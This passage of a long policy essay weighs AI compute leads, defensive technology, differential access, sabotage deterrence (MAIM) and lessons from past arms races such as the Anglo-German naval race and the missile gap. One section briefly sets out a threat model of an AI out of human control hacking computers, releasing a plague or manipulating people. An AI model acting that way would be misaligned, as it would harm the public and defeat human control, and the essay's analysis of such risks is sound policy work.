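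AI might still help attackers more than defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes heightened concern that AI's growing scientific ability could help people develop biological weapons. Several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. That doesn't show that the models would help them, let alone that attackers have gained the advantage. Attackers also have to do difficult physical work that a chatbot can't do for them. But they don't need a regulator's approval or a product that is safe for millions of healthy people, as defenders do. Once an attack has begun, defenders therefore have more slow steps to complete, and a larger data centre would shorten few of them.

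This makes measures that work before an outbreak more valuable. Companies that make custom DNA can screen their orders, and Sandberg suggests research to make this screening more effective. Governments can also stockpile protective equipment, and neither measure needs a new discovery by a frontier model.

### Giving defenders more time

Developers can also help defenders by giving them a capable model before, or instead of, everyone else. This policy is known as differential access, and Project Glasswing is the largest public example.

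Differential access requires someone to decide who counts as a defender. A large software company is an easy choice, but a hospital in a poor country or a volunteer who maintains a small program may never be offered access. Differential access is also in tension with d/acc, because it makes a few AI companies gatekeepers, and Buterin wants protection that doesn't rely on gatekeepers. The two fit together better if the defenders use their early access to make something everyone can have, such as a patch or a verified program.

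Access restrictions also become harder to maintain as an ability gets cheaper to develop. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner compared this with an imaginary world where a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear controls never faced that problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* attributes their partial success to the need for enriched uranium, and notes that they still required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

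Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, add that limiting the spread of AI gets harder as more companies develop it, and that the limits block helpful uses along with harmful ones. They want society to reduce the harm that an ability does once it has spread. Toner's version of this depends on what she calls an adaptation buffer:

adaptation buffer = date the ability becomes widely available − date it becomes clearly foreseeable

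Governments can lengthen the buffer by predicting an ability sooner or by delaying its spread. For example, if tests give six months' warning of a new hacking ability, and freely available models acquire it six months after the first model does, defenders have a year to prepare. They could use that year to train power company staff, build the new ability into security products and plan how to recover from an attack, but it would be too short for larger projects such as replacing the ventilation in every school.

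The warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices create known biological threats. By then, OpenAI had reported that some of its tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. At least 11 months of that buffer have therefore passed by December 2026.

### What could go wrong

Research meant for defence can help attackers or cause harm by accident. Sandberg describes the work of Pyotr Ufimtsev, who in the Soviet Union in the 1960s studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep it secret, and American engineers later used it in their stealth bomber project. A funding committee could misjudge a technology just as badly. Biologists sometimes make viruses more transmissible to prepare for natural ones, and an accident could cause the kind of pandemic they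 want to prevent.

Buterin replies that unclear cases don't make the principle useless, just as people can value freedom without agreeing on exactly what it covers. Sandberg thinks the judgement is easier when the risk comes from a technology's defining feature. A project to make a virus spread better is plainly more dangerous than one to filter it out of the air. For such technologies, it may be sensible to fund the clearly defensive projects and leave the harder cases alone.

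Sandberg also finds an advantage in having many funders. If ten funders each have a 30% chance of supporting a useful defensive project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. But by the same arithmetic, if ten independent laboratories each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous project safe, there is a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead. Many funders therefore help only if they can recognise which projects are dangerous, or if somebody else can stop the dangerous projects.

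In practice, defence has to reach nearly everyone, because an attacker can look for whoever it missed. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that, as models spread, defenders' ability to make the systems already in use hard to misuse matters more than adversaries' access to compute. Buterin would make the owners of equipment legally liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would give companies a reason to secure their machines, though a small clinic might need money more than the threat of a lawsuit. Some defences also protect people who don't have them. For example, when an office has clean air, its workers take fewer infections home.

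Companies may also sell ordinary products as defence. Buterin complains that some people already call themselves d/acc while describing their focus as "OFFENSE", and admits that he himself stretched "defence" to include tools that help communities agree. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that the idea depends on its followers building only what meets its criteria and socially rewarding others who do the same, perhaps for centuries. Incentives usually shape culture, so a moral label may not keep its meaning for long once it attracts money. 80,000 Hours has already promoted a "defensive acceleration" programme that pays founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in their companies.

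Funders can deal with some of this by judging the product, not the label. They could pay for results, such as a measured fall in infections or a proof that anyone can check. Buterin wants better ways to pay for open work, because businesses often can't charge for protection that benefits everybody. He prefers decentralised funding, where many people help choose the projects, to central planning. He accepts that critics have a point when they say funding for shared benefits can favour insiders and projects that sound good.

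The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that defence takes too long. If superintelligence is only a few years away, people have to slow the dangerous technologies as well as accelerate the good ones. He accepts this, and proposes legal liability and, if that isn't enough, a way to cut the world's compute in an emergency. He regards both as temporary, since he expects laptops to match today's supercomputers within about five years. Amodei's report that AI has begun to speed up its own development makes the criticism stronger than it was when Buterin answered it.

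It is strongest against an AI out of human control. Buterin points out that such a system might hack computers, release a plague or manipulate people, so cyber, biological and information defences would each counter one of these threats. But he wrote in 2023 that no group of people using tools by hand could hold its own against an AI that thought a thousand times faster. In the long term, he proposes connecting human brains to computers, which is much more speculative than filters and vaccines. Toner is less confident that adaptation will work against such an AI than against criminals, because people have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

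### How large a compute lead does this need?

Air filters and sewage tests don't require a lead in computing power. Formal verification needs compute to search for proofs, but defenders can use it without having more compute than their opponents. A country that is behind in AI could adopt all three.

Differential access requires a lead in models, because a company can't give defenders early use of a model everyone already has. Compute is one way to get that lead.

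By the earlier calculation of the follower's wait, a leader that relies on spending alone needs 25 times the follower's budget to get a two-year window if costs fall fivefold a year, and 169 times if they fall 13-fold. The largest companies outspend most criminal groups by more than that, so their lead is already long enough, provided nobody steals or publishes a comparable model. The American lead over China, about nine to one, would give 10 to 16 months. That could be long enough to patch important software but is too short for most work on buildings or factories.

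If refitting a country's buildings takes ten years, the leader would need a budget nearly ten million times the follower's, even at the slower rate of fivefold a year. No country can get that far ahead of a rival state. The leader could gain the same time by starting the work earlier or choosing equipment that builders can install faster.

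## How would rival states respond to a bid for superiority?

The calculations so far have treated the rival's budget as fixed. A real rival can respond to the leader by building more data centres, stealing models, negotiating or attacking. A lead that would make a country safer if its rival did nothing could therefore leave both countries in more danger.

### Jervis's four situations

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis uses two variables to explain when states that only want to be safe are most likely to frighten one another. The first is the offence-defence balance. The second is distinguishability, or whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A new fortress alarms few people because it can't be used to invade a neighbour, but a tank can either guard a border or cross it.

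| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | The most dangerous situation. Each state needs more force than the other to feel safe, and neither can show that it means no harm. | One state's preparations still worry the other, but both can be safe at once. |
| **Preparations look different** | Attack is tempting, but peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, and an aggressor's preparations give warning. | The safest situation. States can protect themselves without threatening anyone. |

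The arithmetic of the bicycle lock shows why both variables matter. Let *k* again be the units of defence that one unit of attack can overcome. Two states have *C*₁ and *C*₂ units, and each fears that the other could use everything for attack. Both feel safe only if

*C*₁/*C*₂ > *k* and *C*₂/*C*₁ > *k*

Multiplying the two conditions gives *k*² < 1. If attack takes less computing power than defence, so that *k* is above 1, no division of the world's chips lets both states feel safe. If *k* is a half, both feel safe as long as neither has twice as many chips as the other. With a nine-to-one American lead, China would feel safe only if *k* were below a ninth.

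The result changes if each state can prove that most of its chips can only defend. If *k* is 3 and each state has nine defensive units and two offensive ones, each has 4.5 times as much defence as its rival has attack. This is more than the required 3, so both are safe even though attack takes less computing power than defence.

### Where compute belongs

It is hard to prove that a data centre can only be used for defence, because the same chips can be used for defence, research or attack, and the building looks the same in satellite photographs in each case. In an essay for the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI, doubts that visible signs alone could ever reveal whether a country's compute serves civilian or military purposes.

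Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same collection that this makes AI very hard to control by treaty. Inspectors would have to see so much of a country's industry and armed forces that they would learn secrets worth stealing. Vaynman and Volpe would rather make military AI easier to recognise, by having the leading states and companies form a kind of cartel and agree on marks such as separate hardware or watermarks. Brundage suggests that countries could also account for what each large block of their chips has done, leaving little unexplained "dark compute". Both measures are still proposals, but either would move compute towards the safer row of Jervis's table.

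The offence-defence balance is harder to judge. It usually favours defenders in encryption, may favour attackers in biology, and in hacking depends largely on how quickly flaws are repaired. The political scientist James Fearon, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, expects AI to help defenders in land war, because better targeting is most dangerous to troops crossing open ground. He also thinks hidden intrusions into military computers could discourage attacks, since a commander who can't trust his own systems will hesitate to start a complicated operation. But if one side alone could find all such intrusions and disable the other's communications, it might attack with more confidence.

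Compute therefore belongs in the upper row, but nobody can say with confidence which column it belongs in, so a cautious government will plan for the worse one. By contrast, Buterin favours defensive technologies such as air filters, which a country could put in all its schools without alarming its neighbours. If the same country built a giant data centre and said that it was also for public health, its neighbours could not be sure.

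### Does the theory predict anything?

Some scholars doubt that the offence-defence balance is a useful idea. Jack Levy complained in 1984 that writers had used the term for several things, including how easily an army can take territory, how much an attacker must spend to beat a defender, and how much a state gains by striking first. One of these can favour the attacker while another favours the defender. A cyberattack that turns off a city's lights, for example, might be very cheap but bring the attacker no closer to occupying the city.

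In *War and the Engineers* (2005), Keir Lieber tested the theory on railways, modern firearms and artillery, tanks and nuclear weapons. He found that the balance of technology explained little about when states went to war or how the wars went. Political ambition and the overall distribution of power mattered more. In 1940, France and Britain also had tanks, but Germany used its own much more effectively.

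These objections weaken any prediction that AI will cause war simply because it favours attack, but they are less reassuring about a bid for superiority. If Lieber is right that leaders respond mainly to ambition and power, a government that announces that it aims to be far more powerful than everyone else gives its rivals strong reason to respond.

Charles Glaser revised Jervis's theory in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) by giving more weight to what states believe about one another's motives. Even a state that wants only security can rationally arm when its rival probably wants more than its own safety, and when the extra force will provide more protection than the rival's response takes away. Arming is self-defeating when the response leaves the state weaker than before, or when the buildup convinces a frightened rival that it faces an aggressor.

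In later work Glaser also pointed out that arms races and wars can occur together without the races causing the wars. A state that faces a real aggressor may be right to race, and the war that follows might have happened anyway. The American decision therefore depends partly on evidence about what China wants.

### Why a decisive lead invites attack

The case for a long lead often rests on the claim that it would be decisive, and this claim gives the other side a reason to use force first. Suppose that a government is deciding whether to attack a rival's AI project. Let *p* be the chance that the project, if left alone, would allow the rival to dominate it. Let *L* be the harm it would then suffer, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent this, and *C* the expected cost of the attack, including retaliation. A government that simply weighed expected harms would attack if

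*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

With invented values of *L* = 100, *s* = 0.5, *C* = 20 and *p* = 0.3, the left side is 15, so the government holds back. If the rival makes its promises of victory more believable and the government's estimate of *p* rises to 0.6, the left side becomes 30 and the government attacks, even though the rival has gained no chips.

Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who also wrote for Kreps and colleagues, therefore advises the leading country not to oversell what advanced AI will do for its armed forces. He concedes that the American government has little control over this, because companies that need investors have every reason to make large claims. A later paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), traces the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the winner will have an overwhelming and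 lasting advantage.

According to Mueller, an attacker could target laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power stations, transmission lines, the models themselves, and the people who build or fund them. Possible methods include missiles, malware, sabotage and assassination.

Destroying data centres might slow AI research less than it seems, however. Parrack estimates that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. If an attacker destroyed half of America's chips, a project that pooled the rest would still run at about 70% of the speed it could reach with all of them. China would have to destroy eight-ninths of the chips to slow the American project to the speed of a Chinese one. The United States could also move surviving chips from serving customers to research. These figures leave out the loss of key staff or trained models, which could do more damage than the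 loss of chips.

Chip factories are a more concentrated target, since a large share of the world's most advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Losing those factories would hurt both rivals, but it would do more harm to the one that relies on them more. Mueller compares this to chess, where a player who is losing may gladly give up a rook to take the opponent's queen.

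### Peace through the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that this danger could be a source of stability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of Scale AI, which prepares data for AI companies. They expect any great power to intervene if a rival was building a superintelligence that could dominate it or escape human control. The threatened power would first secretly corrupt the rival's training runs. If that failed, it would launch open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres.

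Each country would expect the other to sabotage its bid for a monopoly, so neither would try for one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they want governments to tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. Their strategy also includes keeping AI chips from terrorists and staying competitive with other states.

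The strategy is almost the opposite of Zuckerberg's rule. It relies on each country's AI projects remaining vulnerable, whereas he wants the defender to be too strong to challenge. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that the strategy would also slow both sides down, because each would hold back the other.

States have sabotaged weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear research, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage against North Korea. But none of the targets had a working nuclear weapon to retaliate with, except North Korea in later years, and it now has an arsenal. A stable balance also requires each side to be able to see and disrupt the other's projects.

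### Seeing, timing and escalation

Nuclear deterrence works because a missile launch is unmistakable, but AI progress has no such moment. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. They think AI sabotage clearly lacks four of these: an obvious line that a rival must not cross, a clear view of the rival crossing it, certainty about who is responsible for an attack, and a shared understanding of the rules. It may also lack the other three, since an attack might fail, the victim might be unable to hit back, and the AI might get out of control by itself.

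An online reply written on behalf of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that states could treat it as a bid for dominance if a rival set thousands of AIs to work on fully automated AI research. Such an effort would probably take months, so others could notice it and interfere. But a country can move toward full automation gradually, and AI already does some of the research at leading companies. A rival would have to judge from the outside when help with research had become automation. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang allow.

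Michael Mazarr of RAND is also sceptical. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets on the other's soil without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival acted could prevent the attack, so each side would feel pressure to act early and on poor information. He and two colleagues had warned in 2025 of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

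Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the nuclear comparison backwards. During the Cold War, neither superpower could disarm the other with a first strike, because both could still retaliate. MAIM instead makes first strikes a normal part of the system.

The risk of escalation makes a threat to sabotage a rival's data centre both less believable and more dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might decide that it would rather risk American domination than nuclear war, in which case its threat of sabotage would deter nobody. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if AI makes networks very secure, covert sabotage would stop working and missiles would be the only threat left.

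Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states will probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so it is better to prepare measures that keep those threats stable. This is a fair answer to critics who treat MAIM as an optional policy. But it doesn't show that the measures would work, and the critics' main complaint is that governments will be acting on guesses.

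Proposals also differ on whether data centres should be easy or hard to attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want them to stay exposed because this reassures the rival that it can still stop a bid for dominance. Frelinger and Mueller want the AI industry to be resilient enough to survive an attack, and Mazarr wants to disperse, conceal and harden it. In the earlier formula, resilience reduces *s*, the chance that an attack succeeds. Cutting *s* from 0.5 to 0.25 would lower the left side from 30 to 15, and the government would not attack. But hardening a project may also make the rival fear that it has to act before the work is finished. As Mueller says, a country can't maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rival.

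### Would anyone really start a war?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think a race would make war more likely, but they give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack simply to stop a rival's AI. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not work. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to picture either going to war over research that looks harmless. But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis because it would not tolerate a shift in Soviet power. Rendall and colleagues think such a gamble would be most likely if one side's AI were plainly improving itself very quickly.

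They see more danger in ordinary crises that AI makes harder to manage. Generals can count aircraft and missiles, but nobody can count AI capability, and tests of it are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win. One of them might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had disabled its weapons. A dispute over Taiwan that the two countries would once have settled could then become a war.

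Fearon thinks the fear of sudden domination is mostly unfounded, because advanced AI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. To change this, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defence against them.

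A first strike would need thousands of steps to go right the first time, with no realistic rehearsal. The attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at about the same time, and the rival could add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. A perfect missile shield would have to stop manoeuvring missiles and large numbers of decoys, and a rival could still smuggle a bomb across the border or send one in by underwater drone. A country with much weaker AI could use many of these countermeasures.

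If Fearon is right, *L* in the formula is much smaller than talk of decisive advantage implies, which weakens both the reason to attack and the reason to race. A two-year lead wouldn't enable a state to defeat China as the coalition defeated Iraq in 1991, because China has nuclear weapons and Iraq had none. Someone therefore can't consistently argue for racing on the grounds that superiority would be decisive and also dismiss the danger of preventive attack on the grounds that nuclear weapons still deter.

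Fearon's argument has two limits. He accepts that states might race to restore deterrents they believed were at risk, and that this could be dangerous even if the deterrents were sound all along. He is also reasoning about a kind of machine that doesn't exist yet. Rendall and colleagues repeat a warning that people speculating about how a superintelligence might defeat a nuclear deterrent could be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

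### Could going faster be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that uncertainty causes more wars than power does. She says the most dangerous period is the one before very capable AI arrives, when nobody knows how far anyone else has got. A faster race would shorten this period. She compares the present uncertainty with the early nuclear age, which brought crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She also expects mature AI to help leaders understand each other, for example by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

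Besides speed, Kreps's argument assumes that governments and competing companies can see roughly how much compute others are using and how well their models perform. A country racing for a decisive lead has good reason to hide this information, and Kreps admits that a state could lose by opening up while its rival stayed secret. Brundage, writing in the same collection, expects hurried companies to neglect safety and security, which would add to the uncertainty.

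She also assumed in 2025 that full human-level AI was 15 to 30 years away. Anthropic now expects transformative systems by 2028. The period she wanted to shorten may already be very short, without the openness that was supposed to make it safe.

### The case for a large lead

A clear lead might still calm a race if it persuaded the follower to give up. Economists often model contests by assuming that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. In this model, two evenly matched sides each spend 25% of the prize's value. If each unit of effort costs the follower nine times as much as it costs the leader, each side spends only 9%, because the follower sees little point in trying and the leader doesn't need to try as hard.

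But spending also rises in proportion to the prize. If both sides believe that three times as much is at stake, each spends an amount equal to 27% of the original prize, more than in the even contest. A leader is therefore most likely to discourage a rival if it has a large advantage and says as little as possible about world domination. The model also lets the follower choose only how much to spend, not whether to steal the leader's work or attack its data centres.

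To discourage rivals, the lead also has to be visible. Outsiders can estimate fairly well how many chips a country has, and a ratio of nine to one looks discouraging. But the best Chinese models are less than a year behind, which makes the contest look close. China may reasonably pay more attention to the gap between models than to the gap in chips.

Supporters of a lead are also right that a rival may exploit restraint. If the United States were nine months ahead and cut its research to half speed while China continued at full speed, China would catch up in 18 months. Followers might slow down too, since they would have less to copy, but no American government could be certain that they would. Jervis used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating no matter what the other does, to show that cooperation is easier when being cheated does less harm. This supports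 Aschenbrenner's point that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down more safely.

Rendall and colleagues object that his plan assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and could then either pressure China into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government with bearable losses. He also assumes that Washington would use its lead to improve safety. They note that the Trump administration has said it intends to dominate AI but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people want. An American monopoly could also help an American leader become a dictator.

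### How China has responded

Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy and strict technology controls typical of the nuclear arms race. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of China racing for lasting dominance comes almost entirely from American companies, officials and commentators. Some of them probably believe it, and some profit from it.

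China's plans give more attention to using AI widely. In August 2025 its government set a target for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which applications and open models matter as much as having the best system. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans develop the technology first, then copy it and put it to use faster. A country following this strategy would want to spy on American laboratories but have little reason to bomb them.

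China has responded to American rhetoric partly with diplomacy. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. Three days later, China's premier proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. China had an obvious interest in appearing the more reasonable side, and a proposal is easy to make, but China has also taken part in talks on AI with the United States in 2026.

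China's response to chip controls has been much more competitive. The United States imposed sweeping restrictions in October 2022. In May 2024 China started the third phase of its state chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), roughly as much as the first two phases together. In December 2024, one day after the United States tightened its controls again, China banned exports to it of gallium, germanium and antimony, materials used in chips and weapons. China suspended the ban in November 2025 during a truce in the wider trade dispute. Chinese companies have also tried to get round the restrictions. Brundage cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that some flew suitcases full of hard drives abroad to train models on chips they couldn't buy at home.

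China's push to make its own chips looks like part of a security dilemma, in which each side answers the other's precautions in kind, but US export controls can't explain all of it. China started its chip fund in 2014, eight years before the main restrictions, and had wanted to depend less on foreign technology for much longer. Easing the controls doesn't necessarily weaken that push either. After Washington let Nvidia resume sales of a weaker AI chip in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it, apparently because they cared more about avoiding dependence than about getting extra compute quickly.

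The evidence so far fits a China competing hard for economic strength and independence better than one racing to build superintelligence first. But that evidence comes mostly from public statements and spending, which would not reveal a secret military project. Chinese intentions could also change. Rendall and colleagues cite reporting from late 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. President Trump has summed up the contest as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Rendall and colleagues warn that Beijing may feel compelled to race if it becomes convinced that Washington already is.

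## What happened in earlier arms races?

In earlier arms races, the side with more money and industry usually stayed ahead, but its lead didn't reliably make it safer. Britain built more warships than Germany and still had to fight it. The United States kept working on an atomic bomb after Germany had given up on building one, and it led the Soviet Union in missiles while many Americans believed it was behind. The useful questions about each race are who led and by how much, what each side knew, how the race ended, and whether the leader was safer afterwards.

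### Britain out-builds Germany

Germany's Navy Bills of 1898 and 1900 aimed at a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the plan, wanted a fleet so dangerous to fight that Britain would have to treat Germany as an equal, though he didn't expect to defeat the Royal Navy. The historian Dirk Bönker explains in *The Making of a Naval Race* (1914-1918-online) that Britain worried more about France and Russia until well after 1906. That changed after Germany passed two more bills, the second of which, in 1908, provided for four large warships a year.

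Britain and Germany misread each other. In the autumn of 1908, Britain's naval attaché in Berlin warned that the Germans had begun one more battleship than planned. The extra ship was a 1909 order that a Danzig shipyard had requested early so that it could keep its workers. During the scare that followed, the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait" spread through Britain, and the government eventually ordered all eight battleships. German leaders feared that the Royal Navy would attack their fleet in port, as it had attacked Denmark's in 1807.

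When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 modern battleships and battlecruisers in service or under construction and Germany had 26, a lead of about 1.7 to 1. Germany also had to pay for a huge army, which it prioritized from 1912. Bönker thinks clear-headed observers in both countries could see almost from the start that Britain would win the naval race, though German naval leaders struggled to admit it.

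He thinks losing the race added to the German elite's panic about their country's place in the world, and that Germany wouldn't have taken the risks it did in July 1914 without that panic. He doesn't think the race caused the decision for war. Anthropic and Aschenbrenner hope that a rival who clearly can't win will negotiate. Germany tried to negotiate in 1912, offering to accept British naval superiority if Britain would stay neutral in a war that Germany hadn't started. Britain refused, partly because it already had that superiority and saw little to gain. Tirpitz was also blocking any agreement that limited his fleet.

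Historians disagree about how far German shipbuilding drove British policy. Some argue that France and Russia remained Britain's main concern. Defence-in-Depth's *Was the Anglo-German naval race a mirage* (2016) disputes this view. If the first group is right, the Anglo-German race is weaker evidence of two countries reacting to each other.

Once the war had started, Britain's large lead in battleships was valuable because it kept Germany from invading and let the Royal Navy blockade German ports. But the lead was little help against submarines, which Germany turned to and which seriously threatened Britain's food supply in 1917.

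### A bomb built against a rival that had stopped

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI first. The original project began because scientists, many of them refugees, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research but never built a large industrial programme. The United States spent about $2 billion on its own bomb.

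The United States spent nearly two years racing against a German bomb project that hardly existed, without knowing that Germany had dropped out. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent an intelligence mission to Europe to find out how far the Germans had got. By November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon.

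Work continued after this discovery. Joseph Rotblat resigned in late 1944 and was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*. He recalled hearing Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's true purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. CERN Courier reports that few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue, even though Germany was close to defeat and Japan was known to lack the resources for a bomb. The first test took place ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

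The Manhattan Project also had the advantage of secrecy, which an AI project would lack. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a country racing for a decisive weapon risks war unless its rivals don't understand the weapon's importance, don't know about the project, or think they can win. Germany and Japan didn't know about the project, and some captured German physicists at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. The Soviet Union knew through its spies, but it was fighting on the same side. The data centres for a modern equivalent would be harder to hide, and their owners announce them to investors.

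The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, a few weeks after the CIA had given mid-1953 as the most likely date. Espionage had helped the Soviet scientists, and theft could similarly shorten a lead in AI. The bomb may have hastened Japan's surrender, though historians dispute how much. The monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948, and within a decade of Hiroshima American cities were at risk of nuclear attack. The Soviet Union might well have built a bomb even if the United States had not, so the monopoly may have done more to postpone that danger than to create it.

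### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. The following August, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his campaign for president. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped bring the estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, and the United States already had several times as many.

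Kennedy's officials began to doubt the missile gap within weeks of taking office, but they expanded the missile force anyway, partly because Congress and the Air Force wanted even more. They eventually settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Glaser calls a buildup that poorly matches a country's real situation "suboptimal arming". *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Belfield and Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) uses his idea to warn against hasty responses to claims about a rival's AI.

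The United States publicly announced its nuclear superiority in October 1961. A year later it discovered that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of long-range missiles and partly to protect Cuba from invasion. The American lead of several to one in long-range missiles therefore helped bring about the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. The Soviet Union then built long-range missiles quickly and had more of them than the United States by about 1970.

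American forecasters also made the opposite mistake, usually predicting too few Soviet missiles during much of the 1960s, as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974. The Soviet Union also kept building after the United States stopped adding launchers in 1967, which is hard to explain if each side only reacts to the other. According to War on the Rocks, several Cold War studies examined this action-reaction model because people feared it had led to badly flawed American policy.

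The same disagreement continues today. The Atlantic Council's *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (2022) cites evidence that the American, Russian and Chinese nuclear programmes are reacting to one another. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the United States is not racing, noting that the country once made thousands of plutonium cores a year for nuclear weapons and won't be able to make even 80 a year until the 2030s.

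### Why missile defence led to more warheads

A shield against missiles may seem like the least threatening thing a country can build. But a rival that relies on retaliation to deter an attack will want to be sure that enough of its warheads can still get through. If it needs *n* warheads to arrive and expects the defence to stop a share *q* of them, it has to launch

*n* / (1 − *q*)

A government that wants 100 warheads to get through its rival's defence needs 200 if the defence stops half of them and 1,000 if it stops nine-tenths. New weapons take years to build, so a cautious government prepares for the best defence its rival might have by then, which may be far better than the one the rival actually builds.

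In the 1960s the Soviet Union started to build a missile defence around Moscow. Partly in response, the United States developed missiles that could each carry several warheads to separate targets. It put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles, for a total of 1,650 warheads instead of 550. The finished Moscow system had only 64 interceptors. The United States had other reasons for the change, including the low cost of covering more targets, but expected Soviet defences were an important one.

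The two governments dealt with this problem in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors at each site. They cut this to one site per country in 1974. The treaty restrained defences for 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. However, the agreement on offensive weapons signed with it limited launchers but not warheads, so both countries kept adding warheads to their missiles. *Nuclear Perils in a New Era*, by Arbatov and Miller, traces the rise and decline of this kind of arms control. The title of Arbatov's essay echoes a 1967 warning by Robert McNamara, then the American defence secretary, about the "mad momentum" of new nuclear weapons.

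President Ronald Reagan revived the idea of a national shield in 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative. It cost about $30 billion over the next decade and never produced a working shield, but even the prospect of one affected diplomacy. At a summit in Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, discussed giving up all their nuclear weapons. The talks failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine the programme to laboratories and Reagan refused.

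A nuclear state, unlike a criminal gang, can respond to better defences by building hundreds more warheads. If an American lead in compute seemed likely to produce a reliable missile shield, China would have good reason to enlarge its arsenal long before the shield existed.

### When nobody can check

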